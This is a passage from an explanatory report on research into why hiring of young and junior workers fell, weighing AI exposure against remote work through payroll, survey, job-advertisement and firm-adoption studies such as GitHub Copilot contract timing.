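| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |

Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimate in the longer sample is half as large, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19-point decline to a 1-point rise. In the shorter sample, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

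The better estimate depends on why education matters. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and something other than AI may have made it harder for young graduates to find work. For example, they could have learned less when universities taught online during the pandemic. In that case education is a confounder, a separate cause that is correlated with AI exposure, and the smaller estimate is better.

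But AI may replace the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case it should affect graduates' jobs in particular. If so, holding education constant removes part of the effect that the economists want to measure, much as a study of smoking would understate the harm if it compared only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs. The larger estimate, which does not hold education constant, would then be better.

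The data give some support to both sides. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment of workers up to about age 30 fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed ones. A problem confined to graduates can't explain that difference. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, however, employment declined generally, with only modest differences by exposure, which looks more like a problem with graduate work as a whole. Comparison by exposure is also limited in these occupations, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. These statistics alone don't establish whether 9 or 18 points is correct, and the true figure may lie between them.

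### Does the gap exist outside ADP's clients?

Compared with the US economy, the ADP sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops, restaurants and hotels. It also has a larger share of people in AI-exposed occupations. About 30% of the records lack a job title, so the economists filled in what they could from the same person's other months. ADP supports the Stanford lab where they work. Outsiders can't inspect the individual records, though the lab publishes results by occupation every month.

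The researchers compared their figures with the American Community Survey (ACS), a large government survey, for the years when both were available. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more slowly young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Industries, 2022 to 2024 | ADP payrolls | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
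| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The national gap in the ACS is a sixth of the ADP figure and not statistically different from zero. In professional, information and financial services the two sources agree closely, so the decline there is unlikely to be due to which firms use ADP. But in education, health and public administration, the ACS shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. Some young people who would once have become bank analysts may now be doing office work at hospitals. Part of the discrepancy may be technical, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration and reweighted the 2024 survey to match. Without weights, the national gap in the ACS grows to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

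Tucker's study uses administrative records that link employees to their employers, rather than ADP data. The records don't contain occupations, so the study ranks industries within each state by their exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. As in the payroll study, the cause was a drop in hiring. Earnings of young workers in exposed industries also grew slightly more slowly.

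By early 2025 the hiring rate in Tucker's data had largely recovered, but the number of hires was still low. The rate is new hires divided by existing staff, and it recovered mostly because the number of staff had fallen. An industry that used to hire 20 young people a year for every 100 it employed has the same rate if it now employs 88 and hires 17 or 18.

Tucker finds that hires dropped immediately after ChatGPT's launch. This timing only partly supports the AI explanation, because so few firms could have used the technology by then. There are also signs of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic, for which Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons.

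### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If exposed occupations take on fewer beginners, more graduates might be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this effect in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because so many finish college at the same time, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the four summers before it.

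Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. The official rate counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so they also used a wider measure that includes the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who want a job but aren't looking. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the wider measure didn't rise significantly in 2026 either. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was linked to the availability of remote work.

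The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, reached a similar conclusion for workers in general. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival either. This kind of analysis is good at ruling out a large disruption of the whole labour market, but it could easily miss a problem confined to beginners in some occupations.

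Other evidence on graduates is less reassuring. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by field of study. It reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Rodgers and Kassens of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which firms keep their staff but recruit few new people. According to Higher Ed Dive, they attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. They mean that employers ask more of applicants, not that machines are doing the applicants' work. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor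 Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* lists only four other factors in the analysis: overall labour demand, manufacturing jobs, immigration and women's federal employment. Any omitted factor that grew alongside demand for AI skills could inflate the share attributed to that demand.

### The estimate of 1.5 million missing office jobs

The largest number in this debate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs and skills. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the institute and its partner, the group RAISE US, extended the trend of 2005 to 2019, which gives about 33.4 million jobs in 2026, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has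 also fallen in absolute terms, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The 1.5 million shortfall depends on a forecast, unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count. The shortfall would disappear if the forecast assumed that white-collar employment would grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before, for reasons unrelated to AI. The report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Its statement that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" matches the payroll evidence on hiring but doesn't identify a cause.

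Levanon, an economist at the institute, had earlier said that AI played a role only late in companies' staff cuts. In Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), Levanon explains that companies realised in 2023 that they had hired too many people and cut back. They then streamlined their work to cope with fewer staff and found they could keep trimming. AI, or the expectation of it, allowed them to extend these savings only in 2025 and 2026. This account is consistent with the early fall in job postings and with hiring that stayed low after interest rates came down.

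Job postings give a more direct sign of trouble for beginners. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. The difference is modest, but it could matter later because junior staff usually acquire tacit knowledge by doing the routine work that AI is now taking over. Irwin and Brown report that the institute warns of the same problem.

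### How hiring can fall without a jump in unemployment

A large gap between occupations can arise without any overall loss of jobs. If exposed and less exposed occupations would each have employed 100 young people, but ten people take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones, the exposed occupations employ 90 and the others 110. By the method behind the 19% figure, the gap is 18%, even though total employment hasn't changed. Each person who switches counts twice, as a loss in the exposed occupations and a gain in the others. Young people's total employment in the ADP sample did fall slightly, but switching could still account for much of the gap.

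Switching would also explain why young people's unemployment has risen less than one might fear while their earnings have suffered. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but ends up managing a shop isn't counted as unemployed. The effect appears instead as lower earnings, as in *Graduating into Disruption*. The payroll study compares base pay within exposed and less exposed jobs, so it can find stable pay in each even if more graduates end up in the worse-paid ones.

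Fairlie and Wu's design would also miss a gradual change. They looked for a jump in 2026 compared with 2022 to 2025, but the decline in the payroll data began early in that period and continued through it. Suppose 60 of every 100 graduates would normally start in exposed occupations, and 19% fewer now do. Eleven graduates then have to look elsewhere. If nine of them find work, unemployment rises by two percentage points over almost four years. One summer's share would be about half a point, which noise in a survey can easily hide. Brookings notes that the CPS sample is too small for much analysis of narrow age groups by AI exposure.

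Low hiring across the economy also complicates comparisons between recent graduates and other groups. When firms everywhere recruit less, young people without a degree and older graduates who have lost their jobs also struggle, so recent graduates can face a worse market than in 2022 without falling behind either group. *Class of 2026*, a report from EPI, a think tank that studies workers' living standards, identifies the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. It finds no large losses due to AI in the high-tech industries where many expected to see them first.

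The missing white-collar jobs are harder to reconcile with the payroll study's finding that even the most exposed occupations grew by 4%. Some of the difference arises because the ADP sample includes only firms that survived the whole period and remained clients, and such firms tend to grow faster than average. It therefore excludes jobs at companies that closed and at new ones, and new firms built around AI may need fewer junior staff from the start.

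## Remote work as a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring

Remote work spread more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, largely in the occupations that now rank as most exposed to AI. In the United States it rose from 5% of all workdays in 2019 to more than 60% during the pandemic, and was still 25% in May 2026, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay by the economist David Deming. If employers find beginners hard to train remotely, they may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Any resulting fall in junior hiring would look like an effect of AI in a study that ranked occupations only by AI exposure.

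In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) measured how far AI exposure and remote work overlap across occupations. They ranked 683 occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure score, and then by the share of job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work. The correlation between the rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Software developers, accountants and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians, janitors and construction labourers are near the bottom. Only occupations with clearly different ranks can help to separate the two explanations, such as lawyers, who rank higher for remote work, and receptionists, who rank higher for AI.

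### Junior hiring in four countries

Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million online job advertisements. Both sources cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The data company Revelio Labs grades each hire on seven levels of seniority, based on job title and earlier career, and the economists count the lowest two as junior. They count an advertised job as junior if it requires no more than three years' experience. In 2019, 65% to 69% of new hires were junior, depending on the country. That share has since fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points in all four countries.

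A difference-in-differences analysis tested whether the fall was larger in occupations more exposed to remote work or generative AI. Financial analysts, for example, score about two standard deviations higher for remote work than construction carpenters do. Taking each exposure alone, a difference of that size predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025, and of about 3 points in the share of job advertisements open to people with limited experience.

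The results change when one comparison includes both exposures. The table shows the average percentage-point change between 2017–19 and 2023–25 for each standard deviation of exposure.

| Outcome | Exposure | Taken alone | Taken together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Junior share of hires | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Advertisements asking for up to three years' experience | Remote work | −1.06 | −1.24 |
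| Advertisements asking for up to three years' experience | AI | −0.56 | +0.27 |

The AI estimate shrinks because of the overlap. The figures imply that an occupation one standard deviation higher for AI is, on average, about 0.66 standard deviations higher for remote work. A comparison that ignores remote work therefore adds 0.66 times the remote-work effect to AI's own effect:

−0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) ≈ −1.35,

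which is almost exactly the −1.34 that AI exposure shows alone. About 70% of the apparent AI effect on hires comes from the correlation with remote work.

The remote-work effect on hires appears in each of the four countries and remains when the economists leave out any one group of occupations. But in one of the British comparisons, AI exposure also predicts fewer junior hires. The AI estimate for all four countries is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to +0.3. That interval overlaps with the one for remote work, so the hiring data are stronger evidence that remote work matters than that it matters more than AI. The data on job advertisements distinguish the two effects much more clearly.

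The comparison may also favour remote work because of how the two exposures are measured. The remote-work score is based on what employers offered, while the AI score is a judgement about what a language model could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated data in which only AI had an effect but its score contained random errors. For advertisements, the analysis never wrongly credited remote work. For hires, it did so in at least 5% of runs only when the errors were as large as the true differences between occupations. Lambert and Schindler consider errors that large implausible, but Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores often predict actual AI use poorly, so such errors are quite possible.

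When the economists replaced their remote-work score with a judgement about which tasks people can do at home, remote work still had a larger effect than AI in all but two comparisons, both of which concerned junior hires within firms. Their main estimates also don't control for education. Adding that control halves the AI estimate in the payroll study, so leaving it out could be inflating the remote-work estimate too.

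### Employers that offered remote work

An occupation's exposure doesn't show what a particular employer did, so Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with other firms whose mix of occupations had similar exposure to both remote work and AI. The junior share of hires fell by 1.2 percentage points more at the remote-work firms than at the others, or 0.9 points after further adjustment for both exposures. The share of advertisements open to less experienced people fell by 0.7 to 1 point more, though that share was already drifting down before the pandemic.

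This is a small part of a total fall of 8 to 11 points. The measure is crude, since one remote advertisement was enough to count, and a better measure might show a larger effect.

A second test compared states and occupations instead of firms. The junior share of hires later fell further where more advertisements offered remote work, but almost all of this effect disappeared once the economists controlled for how common remote work was in the occupation generally. They had expected this control to weaken the result because the two measures are so similar. Still, there is little sign in the hiring data that local differences in remote work within the same occupation had an effect, although the advertisements do show one.

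Firms also choose whether to offer remote work, so those that do may differ from other firms in other ways. Deming cites research by Gregor Schubert showing that firms that adopted remote work during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI. Some of the fall in junior hiring at remote-work firms could therefore be due to AI. Checking this would require data on which firms adopted AI, and Lambert and Schindler had no such data at the scale of their study.

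### Why a beginner may be worth less at a distance

Lambert and Schindler explain the effect with a model in which hiring a beginner is partly an investment. A junior takes up some of a senior colleague's time now and may become a senior later. Let VJ be what a junior is worth to the firm over the years, and VS what a senior is worth. Each extra recruit of the same kind costs more to find than the last, at a rate k. The firm hires until the next recruit costs as much as that person is worth, which means VJ/kJ juniors and VS/kS seniors. The junior share of hiring is then

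junior share = 1 ÷ (1 + (kJ/kS) × (VS/VJ)).

Suppose seniors and juniors cost the same to recruit, and a senior is worth 10 and a junior 8. The junior share is then 8/18, or 44%. If a junior's value falls to 6, the share falls to 6/16, or 37.5%.

Remote work can lower VJ in two ways: supervision may cost more, and juniors may learn more slowly. In a simplified version of the model,

VJ = (c + p × VS) ÷ (q + p),

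where c is what the junior produces in a year minus wages and the cost of supervision, p is the yearly chance of becoming a senior, and q allows for discounting and the chance that the junior leaves. With invented figures of c = 0.7, p = 0.25 and q = 0.15, the junior is worth (0.7 + 2.5) ÷ 0.4 = 8. Suppose remote work adds 0.6 a year to the cost of supervision and lowers p to 0.20, so that learning the job takes five years on average instead of four. The junior is then worth (0.1 + 2) ÷ 0.35 = 6. Slower learning alone would lower the value only to about 7.7, so in this example most of the fall comes from supervision.

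AI could also lower c by doing a junior's routine work more cheaply, so either AI or remote work could explain a fall in the junior share. But the model also predicts that seniors' starting pay will rise relative to juniors' as remote work spreads. Lambert and Schindler find this pattern where remote-work exposure is high, while the estimate for AI exposure has the opposite sign.

The best evidence on learning comes from *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), a study of software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often depending on whether there was a free desk near the team when someone new joined. Engineers whose whole team sat together received 23.9% more comments from colleagues reviewing their code. Most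 of this advantage disappeared when everyone started working from home in 2020, and the economists estimate that losing proximity cut comments by 18.3%. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, so these engineers' projects probably hadn't just come to need less review.

Young engineers and newcomers lost the most feedback, while the economists detected no effect on other engineers. Having just one teammate in the other building reduced comments between people who still sat together by 14.5%. Teams usually moved their meetings online to include the absent person, so everyone else had less contact too.

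After the retailer required staff to come in three days a week, engineers on teams based in one place became 1.4 percentage points less likely than those on scattered teams to introduce serious bugs. This is a large improvement, since such bugs occurred in 3.5% of code changes overall. Less experienced engineers improved about twice as much as the average. But senior engineers wrote less code when they sat near their colleagues.

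In the model, remote juniors take up more of their seniors' time, but at the retailer seniors gave less feedback remotely and got more of their own work done. Slower learning therefore fits the findings better than more demanding supervision does. Both could be true if supervising someone remotely is so tiresome that people do less of it.

The retailer's hiring changed as the theory predicts. It hired older engineers while its offices were closed and younger ones again after the offices reopened, except on scattered teams, where it continued to prefer experience. Emanuel and colleagues studied only one firm, and lost feedback may be easier to see in written code review than in a law office. Research elsewhere suggests that remote work can slow learning in other jobs too, but that the harm is partly avoidable. Lambert and Schindler cite studies by Aksoy and colleagues in which in-person training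 at the start of a job, or one office day a month, made remote workers more productive.

### Unemployment and pay of young workers

The same three economists used the CPS household survey to examine whether remote work harmed young people across the country, which evidence from one retailer can't show. They summarised the results for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026). Unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while unemployment among older graduates fell from 1.9% to 1.8%.

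In occupations that people can do from home, young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while older graduates' fell slightly. In other occupations, the gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon closed. The economists calculate from this difference that remote work explains 64% of the increase in unemployment among young graduates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they found a similar pattern among workers without degrees, so a problem specific to recent graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

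The 64% is a share of a small total increase. If that increase was about 0.6 points, remote work would explain 0.4 points, or four of every thousand young graduates in the labour force. Emanuel describes the figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It treats the relative rise in unemployment in jobs that can be done from home as an effect of remote work, though other things may have affected those jobs after 2019. The CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never worked fall into neither group.

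The unemployment gap between young and older workers in remote-capable jobs opened before generative AI spread, and it remains when the economists control for AI exposure. This is good evidence against AI as the original cause. It provides little evidence about the effects of AI agents, because the 64% calculation ends in 2024. Harrington, one of the three economists, acknowledges in NPR's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) that the picture could change in the next few years.

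One reader objected that experienced people want remote jobs and leave fewer of them for beginners. The economists replied that people rarely change occupation and that the share of the labour force in remote-capable occupations has hardly changed. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because an experienced developer can compete for a remote post without changing occupation. Forked Lightning reports that this competition has widened, with more than 12% of new hires now living more than 50 miles from their workplace, compared with less than 4% of workers in 2019. Remote work could thus reduce junior hiring even if it didn't harm training.

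Temple University reports that its economist Joshua Mask compared the effects of remote work and AI on the pay of people entering the labour market, using CPS data from 2012 to mid-2026. To separate the two effects, he relied on the gap of nearly three years between the arrival of mass remote work and the launch of ChatGPT. New workers in occupations with a lot of remote work earned about 1.8% less per hour and 2% less per year than new workers in other occupations. Mask found no consistent negative effect on pay in AI-exposed occupations.

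The timing supports the remote-work explanation, but lower pay doesn't necessarily mean employers want fewer beginners. Mask points out that someone earning $50,000 might accept $1,000 less to avoid commuting. Mask also mentions learning lost while schools and colleges were closed, and the rise in interest rates in 2022, which came too late to explain a pay gap that began in 2020.

The most recent analysis also points to remote work. *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* (Tedeschi, 2026) uses CPS data to compare employment rates of recent graduates and mid-career workers within each occupation between 2023 and the latest 12 months. It reports a strong effect of remote work on recent graduates and a smaller effect of AI. Tedeschi also reports that employment has fallen slightly more since 2019 among young people without degrees than among young graduates. Those without degrees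 are less likely to work in AI-exposed occupations or from home, so a general shortage of openings probably matters as well.

### Remote-work controls in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation in their payroll study, using the same job-advertisement measure, which Lambert and Schindler gave them. The table shows the percentage-point gap in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25.

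| What the comparison holds constant | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Remote work, interest rates and education together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Remote work alone explains little of the gap in these data. In the longer sample, controlling for it reduces the estimated gap from 17.9 points to 15.2, which is still statistically significant. With all three controls, the estimate falls to 8.0 points and could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 19-point decline to a 3-point rise. Most of that reduction comes from the education control. Whether the payroll data support AI as the cause therefore depends much more on how one treats education than on remote work.

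Some AI-exposed jobs, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, are hard to do from home. Among occupations that are hard to do remotely, young people's employment also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. Remote work can't easily explain that pattern. It also doesn't obviously explain why young people's employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude.

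The gap also kept widening until June 2026, years after remote work had spread, though a single lasting cut in hiring could produce the same pattern. The table doesn't measure how much remote work affects young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list remote work as one plausible contributor to the decline.

### Remote work as preparation for AI

In Forked Lightning, Deming suggests a way to combine the two explanations. He argues that an entry-level office job used to include both routine tasks and an apprenticeship. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, trained nearly 10,000 graduates in 2019 in a $300 million programme. Few were immediately useful, but some would become senior staff. Remote work made the apprenticeship worse and let firms recruit experienced people from much further away instead of training their own.

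Remote work also changed routine tasks. A junior who used to get instructions at a colleague's desk now received them as a support ticket, a comment in a shared document or a message in a chat channel. Firms had to write down procedures that staff had learned by watching. Deming compares this codification to the shipping container, which put goods of every kind into standard boxes that machines could lift. Once office tasks existed as digital records, AI could take them over.

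If this is right, remote work and AI are only partly rival explanations for the fall in junior hiring. Remote work would first have weakened the case for hiring juniors, and AI would have weakened it further from about 2025, when agents such as Claude Code arrived. Deming notes that only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024, which makes AI an unlikely main cause of the earlier decline.

The evidence for this sequence is thin. Schubert found that remote-work firms later invested more in AI, which fits the sequence, but firms with modern management may simply have adopted both. If remote work and AI each made the other more damaging to junior hiring, the junior share of hires should have fallen especially far in occupations exposed to both. Lambert and Schindler found no such interaction within firms. Across states and occupations, the junior share fell by less than the sum of the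 separate effects would predict. However, exposure scores are a poor substitute for records of what firms did, and the data end in 2025, before most use of agents.

Deming also doubts that AI will remain a problem mainly for the young. That would require AI to be good enough for junior work but never for senior work, and a system that keeps improving would not stay at that level.

### Why the studies disagree

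The table compares the main studies, leaving out Fairlie and Wu's, which found only tentative signs of a link with remote work.

| Study | Data | Periods compared | Outcome | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler | Online résumés and job advertisements, four countries | 2017–19 with 2023–25 | Junior share of hires and of advertisements | Remote work |
| Emanuel | US household survey | 2017–19 with 2022–24 | Unemployment of young and older graduates | Remote work |
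| Mask | US household survey | 2012 to mid-2026, relying on the gap between 2020 and ChatGPT | Pay of new workers | Remote work |
| Tedeschi | US household survey | 2023 with the latest 12 months | Employment rates of recent graduates and mid-career workers | Remote work |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls | November 2022 with June 2026 | Number of employees aged 22 to 25 | AI exposure, with remote work held constant |

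The studies cover different periods, which explains some of the disagreement. According to Forked Lightning, the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared. A study that starts in November 2022 leaves out any harm remote work had done by then, while one that ends in 2024 or 2025 misses most of the effect AI agents might have. But Tedeschi's comparison covers about the same period as the payroll study's, from 2023 into autumn 2026, and still finds a larger effect for remote work than for AI. The hiring gap between more and less remote occupations also opened mainly after 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that employers changed their hiring only once emergency remote arrangements had become permanent.

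The studies also measure different outcomes. Suppose a firm used to hire 60 juniors and 40 seniors a year, and AI leads it to hire 48 and 32. It now hires a fifth fewer juniors, but their share of hires is still 60%, so a study of shares would not detect the decline that a count of young employees would show. Tedeschi cites research by Ando and colleagues in which AI exposure was associated with fewer job openings, with similar declines for junior and senior roles. However, a similar decline at both levels can't be the main reason for the payroll study's result, because employment of older workers in exposed occupations kept growing.

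Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis of hiring shares on payroll records. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share after they accounted for remote work, so the choice between shares and counts doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree. They suspect the difference comes from the data. Résumé sites miss people who don't post a profile, and the comparison with government surveys showed that ADP's clients aren't typical of American employers.

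They also defined juniors by age, because the payroll records lack Revelio's seniority grades. A 24-year-old hired above junior level counts as young in the payroll data but not as junior in the résumé data, while a 45-year-old who takes an entry-level job in a new profession counts as junior only in the résumé data. If remote work leads firms to demand a few years' experience, they may still hire 24- and 25-year-olds who have it, so the junior share would fall with little change in the number of young employees.

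## Hiring at firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores are based on the kinds of worker a firm employs, so a law firm that gives every employee an AI assistant has the same score as a law firm with similar staff that bans such tools. To measure how using AI affects hiring, economists can instead compare firms that adopt it with similar firms that don't. The main difficulty is that adopters differ from other firms even before they adopt AI.

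Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, documented these differences using GitHub's records of whether and when 5,414 multinational customers bought its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Early adopters were already hiring more people each month before the product launched. They were also larger, with a higher share of technical workers and a lower share of juniors. Hiring slowed across the sample, even at firms that never adopted Copilot, where the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

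Suppose adopters grew by 6% a year before adopting AI and 4% afterwards, while other firms slowed from 2% to 1%. Adopters' remaining 3-point lead could be mistaken for a benefit of AI, or its fall from 4 points for harm. Only the change in the lead accounts for adopters' faster growth before AI, and it measures AI's effect only if the lead would otherwise have stayed at 4 points.

### Foreign affiliates in 41 countries

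Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) analysed 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, the researchers looked at multinationals' foreign affiliates, which are businesses that a company owns or controls in other countries, such as a German insurer's office in Brazil.

1. If the insurer advertises jobs that involve using generative AI, it counts as an adopter.
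2. The economists look at staffing in the insurer's foreign affiliates, such as the Brazilian office.
3. They compare that office with similar affiliates of companies that haven't adopted AI.
4. They follow both sets of offices over time and measure how the junior share of staff changes once the company adopts AI.
5. The company's adoption serves as an instrument, an outside influence that makes the Brazilian office more likely to use AI but ideally affects its hiring in no other way.

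An upcoming drop in the Brazilian office's need for entry-level workers probably wasn't why its German head office adopted AI. This makes the comparison fairer than one between firms that each decided for themselves whether to adopt it. It could still be misleading if the head office reorganised the whole company at the same time, or if the firms that adopted AI were doing better everywhere for other reasons.

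Affiliates of companies that adopted AI reduced their share of junior employees, mainly by employing more senior people. According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at adopting companies rose by 6.7% over five years, junior employment fell by 3%, and the junior share fell by 1.9 percentage points. In an office with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, those changes would leave about 29 juniors and 75 seniors. The junior share would fall from 30% to 28%, with about two-thirds of the fall due to the extra seniors. Total staff would grow by about 4%, though the paper's evidence for overall job growth is only suggestive.

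Senior employment shifted towards AI-exposed occupations, while junior employment may have shifted away from them. This fits the idea that AI makes experience more valuable, though the result is milder than one might expect from the payroll study's 19% gap. However, adoption is measured by advertisements for jobs that involve AI, and only firms that are recruiting place these, so the measure over-represents firms that are expanding. It also misses firms whose staff use AI but whose advertisements don't mention it.

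### American firms that recruit AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a larger fall in junior employment in the United States. They used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements for about 281,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. To find these advertisements, they searched for AI keywords and had a language model judge which results described such a role. By March 2025 they had identified 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of employment in the data.

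Junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell about 9% relative to them over the next six quarters. The decline came from slower hiring, which was only partly offset by juniors leaving less often. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and this did not visibly change after ChatGPT's launch.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, to exclude the effects of any trouble that hit the whole firm. The result was again about 9%. They found no sign that junior employment at adopting firms responded differently to interest-rate surprises, which is evidence against the explanation that these firms simply cut junior hiring first when money is tight. They also found that tasks a language model could do became less common in adopters' advertisements for juniors,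 but not in those for seniors.

The fall began very soon after ChatGPT's launch, which raises the same doubt as in the payroll data. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut back on jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If they were too optimistic about AI, some of the lost hiring could return. A second comparison, starting from the date of each firm's first integrator advertisement, fits better with AI as the cause. It shows no difference in the two years before that date, a decline from about two quarters after it, and an 8% loss after two years.

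Both studies find that adopters' workforces become more senior, but they disagree about how. In the American data, the growth in senior staff began years before ChatGPT, so it seems to reflect the kind of firm that adopts AI rather than AI itself. Chandar and Klein Teeselink attribute the growth to adoption, which is right only if the adopting affiliates would, without AI, have grown at the same rate as the comparison affiliates.

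Geography may explain some of the remaining difference. Business Standard quotes their finding that junior losses are somewhat larger in richer and more digitised economies, and a multinational might also cut junior recruitment at home before doing so abroad. A firm that hires someone to rebuild its work around AI has probably adopted it more fully than one that only expects applicants to use it. Remote work could also have raised the American estimate, because firms that took it up during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI.

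### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon used the timing of GitHub contract reviews to separate the effect of adoption from the kind of firm that adopts. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve a coding assistant before developers can install it. These people already meet when the company's main GitHub contract comes up for review, so that is the easiest time to add GitHub Copilot. The firms had set their review schedules before Copilot's business version appeared in January 2023, so whether a review came early or late probably had nothing to do with how many people the firm planned to hire.

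A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have the assistant than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The 7.6% average includes many firms whose decision to adopt didn't depend on the review. For firms that adopted because of it, Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring fell 29%, to about 39 recruits a quarter instead of 55. Departures didn't rise. Total technical staff didn't detectably change, since 16 fewer recruits a quarter is only about 0.2% of an average workforce of 8,000.

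The decline was concentrated in junior jobs that consist mostly of writing code. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while firms recruited as many experienced engineers as before. The experienced recruits had about 1.3 more years of potential experience, estimated from their careers, and were more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. Juniors in technical jobs with less coding were not clearly affected.

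Two checks make a coincidence less likely. Contract reviews before the launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and could use evidence of lower staffing needs to sell the product, but the review dates are hard to manipulate afterward.

This is the best evidence so far that an AI assistant can reduce junior hiring, though it covers one occupation at large firms. It also suggests that AI is not the main reason technical hiring fell, because Raymond and Dillon calculate that conditions common to the whole occupation account for at least half of the drop after 2022. The records end in June 2025, before the main shift to agents, and can't show whether the rejected applicants found work at smaller firms.

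### Smaller firms in Denmark

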